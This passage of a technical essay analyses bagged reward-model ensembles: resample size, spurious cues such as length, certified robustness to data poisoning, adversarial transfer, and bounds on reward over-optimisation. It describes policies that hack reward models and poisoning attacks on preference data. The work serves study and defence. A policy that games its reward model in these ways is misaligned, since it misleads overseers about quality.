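If S_Var + S_Bias is negative, this is smallest at g = −(S_Var/S_Bias + 1), and bagging helps while g is below twice that value. If the sum is zero or positive, no resample size helps.

Buja and Stuetzle give an example with S_Var/S_Bias = −4, where the best g is 3 (m = N/3 with replacement or N/4 without). This choice reduces the error by 9 S_Bias/N², compared with 5 S_Bias/N² for the standard bootstrap. At g = 6 (m = N/6 with replacement or N/7 without), bagging no longer reduces the error, and with smaller resamples it increases the error.

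The sample variance with divisor N can have this ratio. Bagging with replacement multiplies it by 1 − 1/m. Buja and Stuetzle's formulas for quadratic statistics give S_Var/S_Bias = 1 − κ, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of the distribution are. For normal data, κ is 3, the ratio is −2 and the standard bootstrap is optimal. A ratio of −4 requires κ = 5, as in a Student t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. With 100 data points, the optimal resample then shrinks the estimate by 3% and lowers its mean squared error by about 2%. With 90,000 points, the reduction in error would be about 0.0025%. Buja and Stuetzle acknowledge that their theory does not explain the much larger gains from bagging trees.

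The rule that squared bias always rises applies only to plug-in bias, the gap between the expected result with N data points and the result the same procedure would give with unlimited data. Squared estimation bias, which measures the gap between the expected result and the truth, can fall instead. One of Buja and Stuetzle's simulations used a two-leaf regression tree to estimate a straight line from 800 points. Smaller resamples reduced both the variance and the squared estimation bias, because the average of many two-step functions is closer to a line than any single one. When the true function was itself a step, the squared estimation bias rose as the resamples shrank.

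Friedman and Hall found the same contrast with larger trees of 50 leaves and ten input variables. For a linear target, smaller resamples lowered both variance and bias, even with 50,000 training points. For a step-shaped target and 500 training points, they lowered variance but raised squared bias to a comparable size, so choosing m involved a trade-off. For a constant target, on which trees are unbiased, and 5,000 training points, variance was lowest at a resample fraction of about 0.6 without replacement and 1.0 with replacement, though the curves were fairly flat there. Variance rose again at the smallest fractions, perhaps partly because the ensembles had only 50 trees.

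A smaller resample size m may move the reward models' average closer to the gold reward or further from it. Smaller resamples could help by blurring the boundaries if a network trained on all the comparisons draws them too sharply. But they will weaken a rare, important distinction if the network needs all the comparisons to learn it.

### Is a bootstrap sample worth 63% of the data or half?

Half-size subagging, or half-sampling, matches the standard bootstrap because both have g = 1. Su and colleagues instead treat a standard bootstrap sample as a subsample of 0.632N comparisons, counting only the distinct ones. Under Buja and Stuetzle's rule, a subsample of that size would match a bootstrap sample of 1.72N draws.

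The discrepancy comes from the duplicates. Friedman and Hall compute the effective size of a bootstrap sample as (Σ n_i)² / Σ n_i², where n_i is the number of times data point i appears. The counts add up to N and their squares to about 2N, so the effective size is about N/2. Counting some points two or three times makes the sample mean less precise than weighting the same number of distinct points equally.

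If s² is the variance within the data set, the mean of a resample drawn with replacement has variance s²/m around the full-sample mean, as in the threshold example. Without replacement, the variance is smaller, about (s²/m)(1 − m/N), because the mean of a large subset cannot be far from the full-sample mean. The two variances agree when the values of g agree, so the spread of the resamples leads to the same match.

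Friedman and Hall tested the prediction on their 50-leaf trees. The figures below are root-mean-squared errors, and those for single trees are calculated from the variances and biases they report.

| Target and training set | Single tree | Half-sampling | Standard bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 5,000 points | 0.293 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| Step, 5,000 points | 0.298 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| Step, 500 points | 0.526 | 0.356 | 0.364 |
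| Linear, 5,000 points | 0.538 | 0.292 | 0.295 |

For some learners, however, 0.632 is the right number. A second copy of the closest point doesn't change a nearest-neighbour prediction, so only the chance that a resample contains a given point matters. Hall and Samworth (2005), in *Properties of bagged nearest neighbour classifiers*, show that bagging such a classifier improves it in large samples only if m is below 69% of N with replacement, or below 50% without. At both thresholds, a resample has a 50% chance of containing a given data point. Above them, the closest training point appears in most resamples and determines the majority vote on its own. At m = N it gets about 63% of the votes, which explains why Breiman saw no gain from bagging nearest neighbours.

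Reward-model ensembles average scores instead of voting, so they have no such threshold. *On the Rate of Convergence of the Bagged Nearest Neighbor Estimate* shows that bagging with averaged predictions can bring the nearest-neighbour method to the optimal rate of convergence, provided m grows suitably with N.

In the Bradley-Terry loss, a duplicated comparison counts twice. Half-sampling therefore seems to approximate a standard bootstrap better than sampling a fraction of 0.632 does, as long as training stops well before the network fits every comparison. If training continued until the network had memorised the data, duplicates would matter less and 0.632 might be closer. At order five, the attenuation factor is 0.031 for half-sampling and 0.101 for a fraction of 0.632, more than three times as large.

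### When averaging flattens bumps

Expansions around a smooth statistic have difficulty explaining large gains from bagging. Friedman and Hall propose a simple model in which the nonlinear part of the error is large from the start. Suppose that training minimises

½t² + w(t + Z),

where t is a parameter with true value 0, w is a bumpy function and Z is a random shift that depends on the data. Without w, training would find the true value. The bumps pull the estimate away from it, and a new data set moves the bumps.

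If w is a sine wave, averaging the objective over resamples multiplies the bump term by about 1 − τ²/2, where τ² is the variance of the shift across resamples. This variance is proportional to g, so smaller resamples flatten the bumps more. Averaging the fitted estimates instead of the objective has almost the same effect when the shifts are small.

Narrow bumps also shrink more than broad ones. For a wave of frequency ω and normally distributed shifts, the exact factor is e^(−ω²τ²/2). With τ = 0.5, a wave of frequency 1 keeps 88% of its height and one of frequency 4 keeps 14%.

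In Friedman and Hall's analysis, bagging a symmetric bump reduces variance if the second and fourth derivatives of w at the origin have opposite signs, as they do for a sine wave at its crest. If the signs agree, the extra noise from resampling reinforces the existing error and variance increases. Bagging an asymmetric bump also introduces bias. Friedman and Hall expect little benefit when the bumps are in the same place for every data set. In a reward model, such fixed bumps would be common error.

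### Do learners with more high-order variance need smaller resamples?

Since γ_c falls so steeply with c, it is tempting to conclude that a complex learner, with much of its variance at high orders, needs small resamples. Su and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. They assume that the squared bias is at most b · m^(−2β), with constants b and β, and that the learner has no terms above some order M. Replacing γ_c by its upper bound, they look for the m that minimises

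b · m^(−2β) + Σ_{c=1}^{M} (m/N)^c · C(m, c) · V_c.

The theorem compares two learners with the same b and β. Their variances V_c are equal below a certain order. From that order up, the more complex learner's variances are at least as large as the simpler one's, and at least one is strictly larger. Every variance term in the sum increases with m, so this extra variance adds more error when resamples are large. The best fraction for the more complex learner is therefore no larger than for the simpler one.

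The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It minimises an upper bound on the error, and the resample size that minimises the bound may not minimise the error itself. It also holds V_c fixed while m changes. Under that assumption, the order-one variance of a single model is m · V₁, so the model would become less reliable as it receives more data. For a sample mean, V₁ is actually s²/m², and the ensemble's variance does not depend on m. The theorem also covers only fractions of at least M/N. Su and colleagues suggest that M is of the order of N for learners that memorise their data, which could exclude the small fractions they recommend for such learners.

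The proof also does not depend on the extra variance being of high order, and would work equally well if it were of order one. Isolating the effect of the order requires keeping the total variance fixed, as Su and colleagues do in a worked example with variance at only two orders. A simpler example puts all the variance at a single order c. Suppose the squared bias is 0.05/a, where a = m/N, and a member's variance is 1 for every m. The ensemble's mean squared error is then about 0.05/a + a^c, which is smallest when a = (0.05/c)^(1/(c+1)).

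| Order of the variance | Best fraction m/N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.62 |

For a given amount of variance, a higher order calls for a larger resample, because moderate fractions already eliminate high-order variance and shrinking the resample further only adds bias. Su and colleagues note that at order 100, a fraction of 0.63 leaves about 10⁻²⁰ of the variance. Very small resamples are most justified when a learner has a lot of low-order variance that does not shrink with more data.

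Su and colleagues' experiments are compatible with this reading. They compared ensembles of 100 regression trees on nine public data sets with between 1,440 and 44,484 rows. They trained shallow trees, with a maximum depth of three, on the original data. They trained deep trees, with unlimited depth, after adding noise to the targets with a standard deviation 1.5 times that of the targets. Cross-validation selected fractions of about 0.60 to 0.65 for the shallow trees and mostly 0.1 to 0.3 for the deep ones.

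Part of this difference comes from the design. The search covered only fractions from 0.6 to 0.95 for shallow trees and 0.1 to 0.4 for deep trees, so the two could not have ended up with the same fraction. The fractions selected for shallow trees were near the bottom of their range, and an even smaller one might have worked better. Depth and noise also changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

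Compared with a fixed fraction of 0.632, which is a more informative baseline, the smaller fractions reduced the mean squared error of the deep trees on all nine data sets, by 1.8% to 20.7%. For the shallow trees, the selected fractions improved on 0.632 by less than 1%. Su and colleagues also used smaller bootstrap samples in random forests. With deep trees and noisy targets, the error fell by as much as 20.4% relative to standard forests.

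Nearest-neighbour predictors gained more from small fractions, which reduced the error by 21% to 27% relative to 0.632 when each member copied a single noisy label. Su and colleagues attribute this to high-order interactions. However, the calculation for pure noise above puts three quarters of the variance at orders one and two, which suggests a simpler cause. Reducing the fraction from 0.632 to 0.1 lowers the noise in the averaged prediction from 46% to 5% of the label noise.

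When each member averaged 20 neighbours and the targets had no added noise, larger resamples were often better. On the sarcos data set, the mean squared error was 0.0597 at a resample fraction of 0.632, 0.0511 at 0.8 and 0.0460 at the selected fraction. With smaller resamples, each member averages over a wider region and blurs more of the real structure, because 20 neighbours within 63% of the data reach about as far as 32 within all of it.

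## Does smoothness in the training data limit what a policy can exploit?

The results on smoothing and variance all hold one response fixed and vary the training data. When a policy is optimised, the data and the reward model stay fixed while the policy changes its responses to raise the score. Write the score as r̂(y; S), where y is the response and S is the set of comparisons. Data smoothness means that the score changes gradually with S when y is fixed, and input smoothness means that it changes gradually with y when S is fixed, for example as an answer gets longer. Buja and Stuetzle's theorem concerns only data smoothness, whereas a policy exploits how the score varies with y.

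A reward model can be smooth in the training data without being smooth in the input, and vice versa. A rule that gives a point to every answer over 200 words, regardless of the training comparisons, is smooth in the data but jumps in the input. If training either switches on a bonus of 0.01 points per word or leaves it off, the reward is smooth in the input but can jump when the data changes. The stability bound of Soloff and colleagues holds at every response, but it too concerns only changes in the data.

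### Where bagging smooths the input as well

With decision trees, smoothing over the data also smooths the prediction as a function of the input. Bühlmann and Yu explain why with a variant of the threshold statistic that bagging turned into a ramp. Their predictor equals 1 if the input x is at least the sample mean and 0 otherwise, so the data only determine where the step falls. Moving the data up therefore has the same effect as moving x down, and averaging over resamples produces a ramp in x as well.

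A one-split tree, or stump, works similarly, except that training also has to choose where to split. The error in the split's location shrinks only as N^(−1/3), more slowly than the N^(−1/2) of a sample mean. The ordinary bootstrap does not reproduce the distribution of this error, so Bühlmann and Yu analyse subagging instead. Their large-sample formula implies that, averaged over data sets, subagging with a fraction a of the data makes the transition between the two levels a^(−1/3) times as wide as for a single stump, which is 1.26 times for half the data and 2.15 times for a tenth.

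A reward model with a single split on length, trained on all the data, might give 0 points to answers below 200 words and 1 point to the rest. If the splits of members trained on a tenth of the data are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 20, the bagged score of an answer with x words is Φ((x − 200)/20). This score rises by at most 0.02 points per word. With subsets an eighth as large, the standard deviation doubles to 40 words, because it is inversely proportional to the cube root of the subset size, and the maximum slope halves.

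Now suppose the gold reward switches from 0 to 1 at 220 words. The reference policy writes 150 words, and the optimised policy loses 0.005 points for each additional word, as a stand-in for the KL penalty.

| Reward model | Length the policy chooses | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stump | 200 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bagged, spread of 20 words | 233 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Bagged, spread of 40 words | 247 | 0.88 | 1 |

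The policy stops at 200 words when optimised against the single stump, because further words are penalised and don't raise the score. At that length, the stump overstates the reward by a full point. Against the bagged scores, the policy keeps adding words as long as each one raises the score by more than 0.005, which takes it past the true threshold. Bagging helps here because the members disagree across the range where the single stump is wrong. If the true threshold were at 260 words, both bagged scores would still lead the policy to stop too early.

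Averaging also leaves the plateau unchanged. Every member gives a 1,000-word answer the full point. If readers dislike answers that long but the training data contain none, no member has a split there, so their scores agree. Bühlmann and Yu likewise find the gain from bagging stumps in a narrow region around the split. In their simulation with 100 data points, bagging reduced the mean squared error around the stump's own average prediction by 56%, and half-size subagging by 59%. They warn that very small subsamples can make predictions worse at moderate distances from the split, where a single stump is already fairly reliable.

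### Linear scores stay linear

Suppose that each member scores a response y as a weighted sum of its features, r̂_b(y) = w_b · f(y). The bagged reward is then w̄ · f(y), where w̄ is the average weight vector, so it is also linear in the features. If the members add between 0.2 and 0.4 points per heading, with a mean of 0.3, the bagged reward adds 0.3 points per heading, or 30 points for an answer with 100 headings. Removing any one comparison from the training data may hardly change the weights, but the score still grows without limit with the number of headings.

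An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that neural networks are vulnerable to such inputs because they behave much like linear models. In a linear model with n input values, shifting each value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases the score by ε·n times the average absolute weight, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. Common networks consist of nearly linear pieces, and their outputs can become more extreme far from the training data.

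Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network that they had trained on handwritten digits. It assigned a digit to 98% of the noise images with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these was 93%. A radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from the examples it has learned, made no such errors. A model's output far from the data depends on the shape of the fitted function, and if all the functions in an ensemble grow in the same direction, their average grows in that direction too.

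### How often does a resample lack a spurious cue?

A preference for length that runs through the whole data set is common error, and even small resamples usually contain it. Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons for reasons unrelated to quality. In resamples of size m, this share has a standard deviation of √(0.24/m), which is half a percentage point for m = 9,000. Even with m = 100, shorter answers win most comparisons in only about 2% of resamples. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that length can remain a target for reward hacking unless training explicitly separates it from content quality.

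A rarer cue might be missing from some members' training data. If it occurs in a share q of the comparisons, a resample of m comparisons drawn with replacement lacks it with probability (1 − q)^m. The size of the full data set affects this probability only through m.

| Resample size m | Cue in 1% of comparisons | Cue in 0.01% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10⁻³⁹³ | 0.00012 |
| 9,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.41 |
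| 900 | 0.00012 | 0.91 |

In a data set of 90,000 comparisons, 0.01% is nine comparisons. With standard bagging, only one resample in 8,100 leaves out all nine. With resamples of 9,000 comparisons, 41% leave out all nine. If the other members learn the full bonus for the cue, the bagged reward still includes 59% of it, which may be enough for a policy to exploit.

For half the resamples to miss a cue, m must be about 0.69/q, which is about 6,900 comparisons for the cue in 0.01% of the data and 69 for the cue in 1%. About half the resamples would then also miss any genuine distinction that is equally rare.

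### What certificates against data poisoning guarantee

Bagging does give provable protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters, adds or deletes training examples so that the resulting model makes particular errors. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) computed how many examples an attacker can change without changing the majority vote of a bagged classifier on a given input.

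Suppose the attacker alters r of the N examples. A resample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/N)^m, and members trained on such resamples vote as before. The attack can therefore move at most a share 1 − (1 − r/N)^m of the votes from the leading label to the runner-up. If the leader was ahead by a share Δ of the votes, it stays ahead as long as

2 · [1 − (1 − r/N)^m] < Δ.

Jia and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the learner. An ensemble of reward models could vote on which of two given responses is better. With N = 90,000, an unlimited ensemble and a unanimous vote, the guarantee is as follows.

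| Resample size m | Altered comparisons that cannot change the vote |
|---|---|
| 90,000 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 6 |
| 900 | 69 |
| 90 | 690 |

Standard bagging provides no certificate, even when all members agree. A unanimous vote is certified only while fewer than half of the resamples contain an altered comparison, by the same calculation as for the spurious cue. A cue in 1% of the data would appear in 900 comparisons, more than any row of the table covers. The guarantee also depends on voting. If the ensemble instead averages scores between 0 and 1, the same argument limits the change in the average to 1 − (1 − r/N)^m. For unbounded scores, it gives no limit.

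Small resamples can work well on easy tasks. On the MNIST collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on 100 images each. The networks' vote was provably correct for 91.1% of the test images, no matter how an attacker changed 100 of the 60,000 training images. Larger resamples gave better accuracy on clean data, but the certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned images grew. On a harder image task, members that started from a pretrained network did much better. Reward models also start from pretrained networks, so they may work with smaller resamples than networks trained from scratch, provided the pretrained network is sound.

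Later methods restrict how many members each example can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) divides the data into disjoint parts and trains one member on each, which yields exact certificates instead of statistical estimates. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single attack can change at once, and replaces the random draws with a fixed hashing rule to reduce that number. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds that, for very wide networks, a few large parts can do better than very many small ones when the certificate also accounts for each member's own resistance to flipped labels.

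Actual attacks may also be weaker than the worst case. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10% of a preference data set. With Starbucks as the target, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single language model and 1.6% of the time against an ensemble of 20 language models that voted on each next token. With Trump as the target, the rates were 35.7% and 1.5%. In the worst case, as few as ten altered examples, each in a different part of the data, could swing half of the 20 votes. Averaging rewards may protect less well than voting, because a minority of models still affects the average even when it would be outvoted.

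All these certificates assume that the test inputs are fixed and the attacker can change the training data, so they give no guarantee against someone who leaves the data alone and searches for a bad input.

### Do chosen inputs fool every member?

If the members had different weak points, an input that exploits one member would have little effect on the average. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with twelve digit-recognition networks that differed only in their random seeds. A single such network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images made for it. The ensemble misclassified 87.9% when the images targeted one member and 91.1% when they targeted the whole ensemble. The 91.1% figure is the closer comparison, because a policy trained on the average reward also targets the whole ensemble. However, the twelve networks shared all their training data, whereas bagged members share only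 part of theirs.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), two networks of the same design each learned from a different half of the MNIST training images. The smallest changes that fooled one network fooled the other in only 6% to 8% of cases, compared with a little over 2% for random noise of the same size. Enlarging the changes by a factor of about 1.7 raised the rates to 43% in one direction and 27% in the other. For two networks with different designs but trained on the same half of the data, the enlarged changes transferred at least 96% of the time. Training on different data therefore reduced shared errors considerably, but it helped less for inputs further from ordinary ones, so it may offer less protection against policies with a large KL budget.

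The type of learner matters too. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) split a dataset into five disjoint parts and trained one model of each type on each part. Adversarial images transferred between logistic regressions more than 94% of the time and between deep networks at least 49% of the time. The rates were lower for decision trees and nearest neighbours. Bagged members train on overlapping resamples, so they have more data in common than these models did and would probably share at least as many errors.

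Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different subsets learn similar weights because learning generalises, and that similar weights have similar weak points. This would be a problem for bagging, because a model that is very stable under changes of data would have errors that transfer especially well. To test the idea, they compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier. When both models misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for every shared error.

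Low transfer of adversarial inputs between members would not be enough to protect the ensemble either. Random forests average decision trees grown on bootstrap samples, and trees share relatively few adversarial inputs. Yet *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) found random forests "extremely susceptible" to a search that takes all the trees into account. For image networks, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) reduced transfer by training members to differ from one another, which resampling alone doesn't do. But *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that reducing transfer is not enough to make the whole ensemble robust.

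Most of this evidence comes from small alterations to images, while a policy writes new text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked language reward models by training a policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the first model transferred weakly, and those on the other two did not transfer between them.

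This low transfer overstates how different the models' errors are, because the search rewarded disagreement. It would miss a bad response that both models scored highly, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment with a gold reward model is more informative about sampling error. The two proxies differed only in the order of their training data, yet for every test prompt the search found a response that the target proxy rated above average and the gold model rated extremely low. Averaging the two proxies would lower many of these mistakenly high scores. But a policy trained simply to maximise the target proxy's score, for three times the best number of steps, produced equally clear failures on only 1.3% of test prompts. It often wrote good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting.

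A search that doesn't reward disagreement can find responses that score well with other judges. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to write preambles that raise the scores one language-model judge gives to other models' responses. The resulting responses also scored highest with the other judges. Either shared biases or a real improvement in the responses would explain this. Distinguishing the two would require optimising against the average of several judges and checking the winning responses against a gold reward.

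## Can the remaining error be turned into a bound on exploitation?

An averaged reward model still contains some error. How much a policy can gain from this error depends on the error's size and how widely the policy searches. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) combines these two quantities in a bound on how much the averaged model overrates the response that best-of-n selects.

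### The search bound

For a fixed prompt, write the averaged score of a response y as

r̄(y) = r*(y) + o + e(y),

where r*(y) is the gold reward and o is an offset shared by all responses to the prompt. The remaining error e(y) averages to zero over the reference policy's responses. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the offset undetermined. It adds to the overstatement of every candidate equally, so it has no influence on which candidate wins.

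The bound also needs an assumption about how often large errors occur. The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter v if

E exp(t · e(y)) ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every number t.

Large errors are then roughly no more frequent than under a normal distribution with variance v. If the errors are normal, v is their variance; otherwise it is at least their variance and can be much larger.

Now draw n candidates with errors e₁, …, e_n.

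1. For any t > 0, the exponential of t times the largest error is one of the terms exp(t·e_k), so it is at most their sum. The sum has an expected value of at most n · exp(t²v/2).
2. By Jensen's inequality, exp(t · E max e_k) is no larger than E exp(t · max e_k). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E max e_k ≤ (ln n)/t + tv/2.
3. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n / v), where it equals √(2v ln n).

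The selected response cannot have a larger error than the largest among the candidates, so

expected overstatement ≤ o + √(2v ln n).

A similar comparison limits the loss of gold reward. The selected response scores at least as high as the candidate with the best gold reward. Any shortfall in its gold reward must therefore come from a difference between their errors, which is at most the largest error minus the smallest. Applying the bound to e and to −e gives

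expected loss of gold reward ≤ 2√(2v ln n).

The argument does not require the candidates' errors to be independent. With v = 0.1 and n = 64, the root term is 0.91. It grows slowly with n, reaching 1.48 at n = 60,000. Replacing ln n with ln(n/δ) limits the overstatement with probability 1 − δ instead of on average. At n = 64, this raises the root term from 0.91 to 1.20 for 95% confidence.

Normal errors come fairly close to the bound if the candidates hardly differ in gold reward, because selection then depends only on the errors. The largest of 64 independent normal errors with variance 0.1 averages 0.74. But if the gold reward is also normal, independent of the error and has variance 1, selection depends mostly on real quality. The selected response's predicted reward then exceeds its gold reward by 0.22 on average, and its gold reward is only 0.11 below that of the best candidate, whereas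 the bound on this loss is 1.82. Across Afrin and Shihab's 120 simulated settings of this kind, the loss never exceeded 12% of its bound.

### The bound for a KL budget

Reinforcement learning has no fixed number of candidates, but the KL budget D can take the place of ln n. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality states that for any function h of the response and any policy π with divergence D from the reference policy,

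E_π h ≤ D + ln E_ref exp(h).

Setting h = t·e gives t · E_π e ≤ D + t²v/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2D/v) then yields

E_π e ≤ √(2vD).

Mroueh proves this inequality for the reward itself in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, and the same steps work for the error. The policy that maximises the gold reward within the budget cannot have a higher average proxy score than the policy that maximises r̄ within the same budget. Its advantage in gold reward is therefore at most the difference between the two policies' average errors. Neither average error exceeds √(2vD) in size, so the loss of gold reward is again at most 2√(2vD).

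For best-of-64, D is at most 3.17 nats, so the KL version of the bound is 0.80, compared with 0.91 for the search bound. With D = 10 and the same v of 0.1, the KL bound is 1.41. If the errors have tails closer to exponential than to normal, Mroueh's result adds a term c·D, where c describes the tail. With c = 0.2, the bound at 10 nats would be 3.41.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the inequality becomes an equality for the optimal policy when the reward is normally distributed. A policy could therefore reach √(2vD) if its proxy consisted only of normally distributed error. A useful proxy also contains gold reward, and the policy uses part of its budget to increase it.

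Both bounds rise steadily with the amount of optimisation, so neither predicts the peak in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) points out that the possible gain in gold reward is itself limited to the order of √D. Comparing that limit with either bound does not show where the decline begins.

### Why the members' scores cannot reveal common error

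To use either bound, one needs v for the average of the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab start from members whose errors all have variance σ² across responses and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. With B members, the average has an error variance of

σ² · (1/B + (B − 1)ρ/B),

which is what B/(1 + (B − 1)ρ) independent members would give. With ρ = 0.7, ten members are worth 1.37 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 1.43.

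For fixed σ² and B, a lower correlation ρ always improves the bound. Smaller resamples tend to lower ρ, but they may also increase σ². If smaller resamples reduced ρ from 0.7 to 0.5 but raised σ² from 0.10 to 0.16, the error variance of a very large ensemble would rise from 0.07 to 0.08.

It is tempting to estimate the remaining error from how much the members disagree. If they share the same offset, the expected variance of their scores around the ensemble average is

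σ² · (1 − ρ)(B − 1)/B.

Disagreement among the reward models does not determine the error variance of their average. With B = 10 models, each with error variance σ² = 0.10 and pairwise error correlation ρ = 0.7, the disagreement is 0.027 and the average has error variance 0.073. With σ² = 0.06 and ρ = 0.5, the disagreement is still 0.027, but the average has error variance 0.033.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores can close this gap. If we add to the gold reward any function h(y) that averages to zero over the candidate responses, and subtract it from every member's error, the scores stay the same but the common error changes by h. For example, suppose that ten members all give long answers an extra point. Their scores are the same whether readers value the length at one point, in which case the members are right, or are indifferent to it, in which case all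 ten overstate the reward.

Estimating v therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or an exact checker. If that measure has independent noise with variance τ², the estimated error variance of the ensemble average increases by τ² while the disagreement does not change, so the noise cannot be distinguished from common error. Afrin and Shihab remove the noise by using two measures with independent noise and taking the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors. An exact checker and a human rater might have independent noise, but two related language-model judges probably would not.

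Afrin and Shihab also derive a certificate that replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a known range for the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, estimating the variance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 240,000 pairs of responses. The simplest form of the certificate also adds (c/3) · ln(n/δ) to the bound, where c is the largest possible error. With c = 2, n = 64 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 4.8, which is more than the largest possible error. In their own test with 80 pairs, the certificate was valid but uninformative.

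### How variance across training sets enters the bound

The parameter v describes how the error of one fixed reward model varies across responses, while bagging theory describes how the score of one fixed response varies across training sets. The following derivation connects the two and does not come from any of the cited works.

Let S be all the randomness in training (the comparisons, the resamples and the seeds). The total error on a response y is r̄(y; S) − r*(y).

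1. Average this error over S to obtain the bias of the response, bias(y). The remainder is the sampling error s(y; S), which averages to zero over S for every response.
2. For a fixed S, the variance of the total error across responses is Var_y(bias) + Var_y(s) + 2 Cov_y(bias, s).
3. Average over S. The covariance term disappears, because it is linear in s and s averages to zero.
4. For a fixed S, Var_y(s) is the mean of s² across responses minus the square of its mean. Averaged over S, the first part becomes the sampling variance of a typical response. The second becomes the variance of a shift that affects all responses alike.

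The expected variance across responses is therefore

E_S Var_y(error) = Var_y(bias) + E_y Var_S(r̄) − Var_S(E_y r̄).

The subtraction removes any shift common to all responses, which is part of the offset and does not affect selection. The last two terms together equal half the average sampling variance of the score difference between two random responses.

Suppose a typical response's score has a sampling variance of 0.08, of which 0.02 is a shift common to all responses. Sampling error then contributes the remaining 0.06, and a bias variance of 0.04 brings the total to 0.10. The table shows how the bounds for best-of-64 change if bagging halves the contribution of sampling error or, as a limiting case, removes it. The last column gives the actual overstatement, without the offset, if errors and gold rewards are normal and independent and the gold reward has variance 1.

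| Sampling variance | Total with bias variance 0.04 | Search bound | KL bound | Overstatement in the normal example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Halving the sampling variance lowers the search bound by 16%, and removing it lowers the bound by 37%. In the normal example, the same changes reduce the overstatement by 29% and 59%, because the overstatement is nearly proportional to the error variance and the bound is proportional to its square root. If most of the selection acts on real quality, bagging can therefore reduce the overstatement by a larger percentage than it reduces the bound.

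The attenuation factors of subagging determine how much smaller the sampling term is than a single member's. Changing the resample size can also change the bias term. If smaller resamples halved the sampling variance from 0.06 to 0.03 but raised the bias variance from 0.04 to 0.07, the total would still be 0.10.

Putting this total into the bounds involves two approximations. The first is that the total is an average over training sets, whereas a developer has only one. This is harmless if the bound only has to hold on average over training sets, because the mean of a square root never exceeds the square root of the mean. The second approximation, using a variance in place of the sub-Gaussian parameter, is riskier. Suppose that 99% of responses have normal errors with variance 0.09 and that 1%, perhaps the strangest ones, have normal errors with variance 1.09. The overall variance is 0.10,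 but the sub-Gaussian parameter is 1.09, which raises the search bound for n = 64 from 0.91 to 3.01. That is too high for 64 candidates, which usually include at most one response from the 1%. With thousands of candidates, the 1% would account for most of the largest errors.

### What a larger ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ask what happens to the policy itself as an ensemble grows. They consider the optimal policy for a given KL penalty λ, which reweights each response by

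w(y) = exp(r̄(y)/λ) / E_ref exp(r̄/λ).

The policy changes the mean of any quantity q by the covariance of q with w under the reference policy, since E_π q = E_ref(q·w) and w has mean 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply this to the gold reward. Applying it to the error gives the exact increase in overstatement rather than a bound. One can estimate this increase from reference responses with known gold rewards, before any reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in reward, although small values of λ required more.

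If two policies are trained on different rewards, the gold rewards they achieve differ by at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the two training rewards under the reference policy. If the B ensemble members are independent draws from some distribution of bounded rewards, their average differs from the mean of that distribution by order 1/√B. The expected gold reward of the policy trained on the average therefore converges at the same rate to that of the policy trained on the mean reward.

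A large enough ensemble eliminates over-optimisation if the mean reward equals the gold reward, but if the mean reward is biased, the policy converges just as reliably to one that exploits the bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain why ensembles fail when their members share mistakes.

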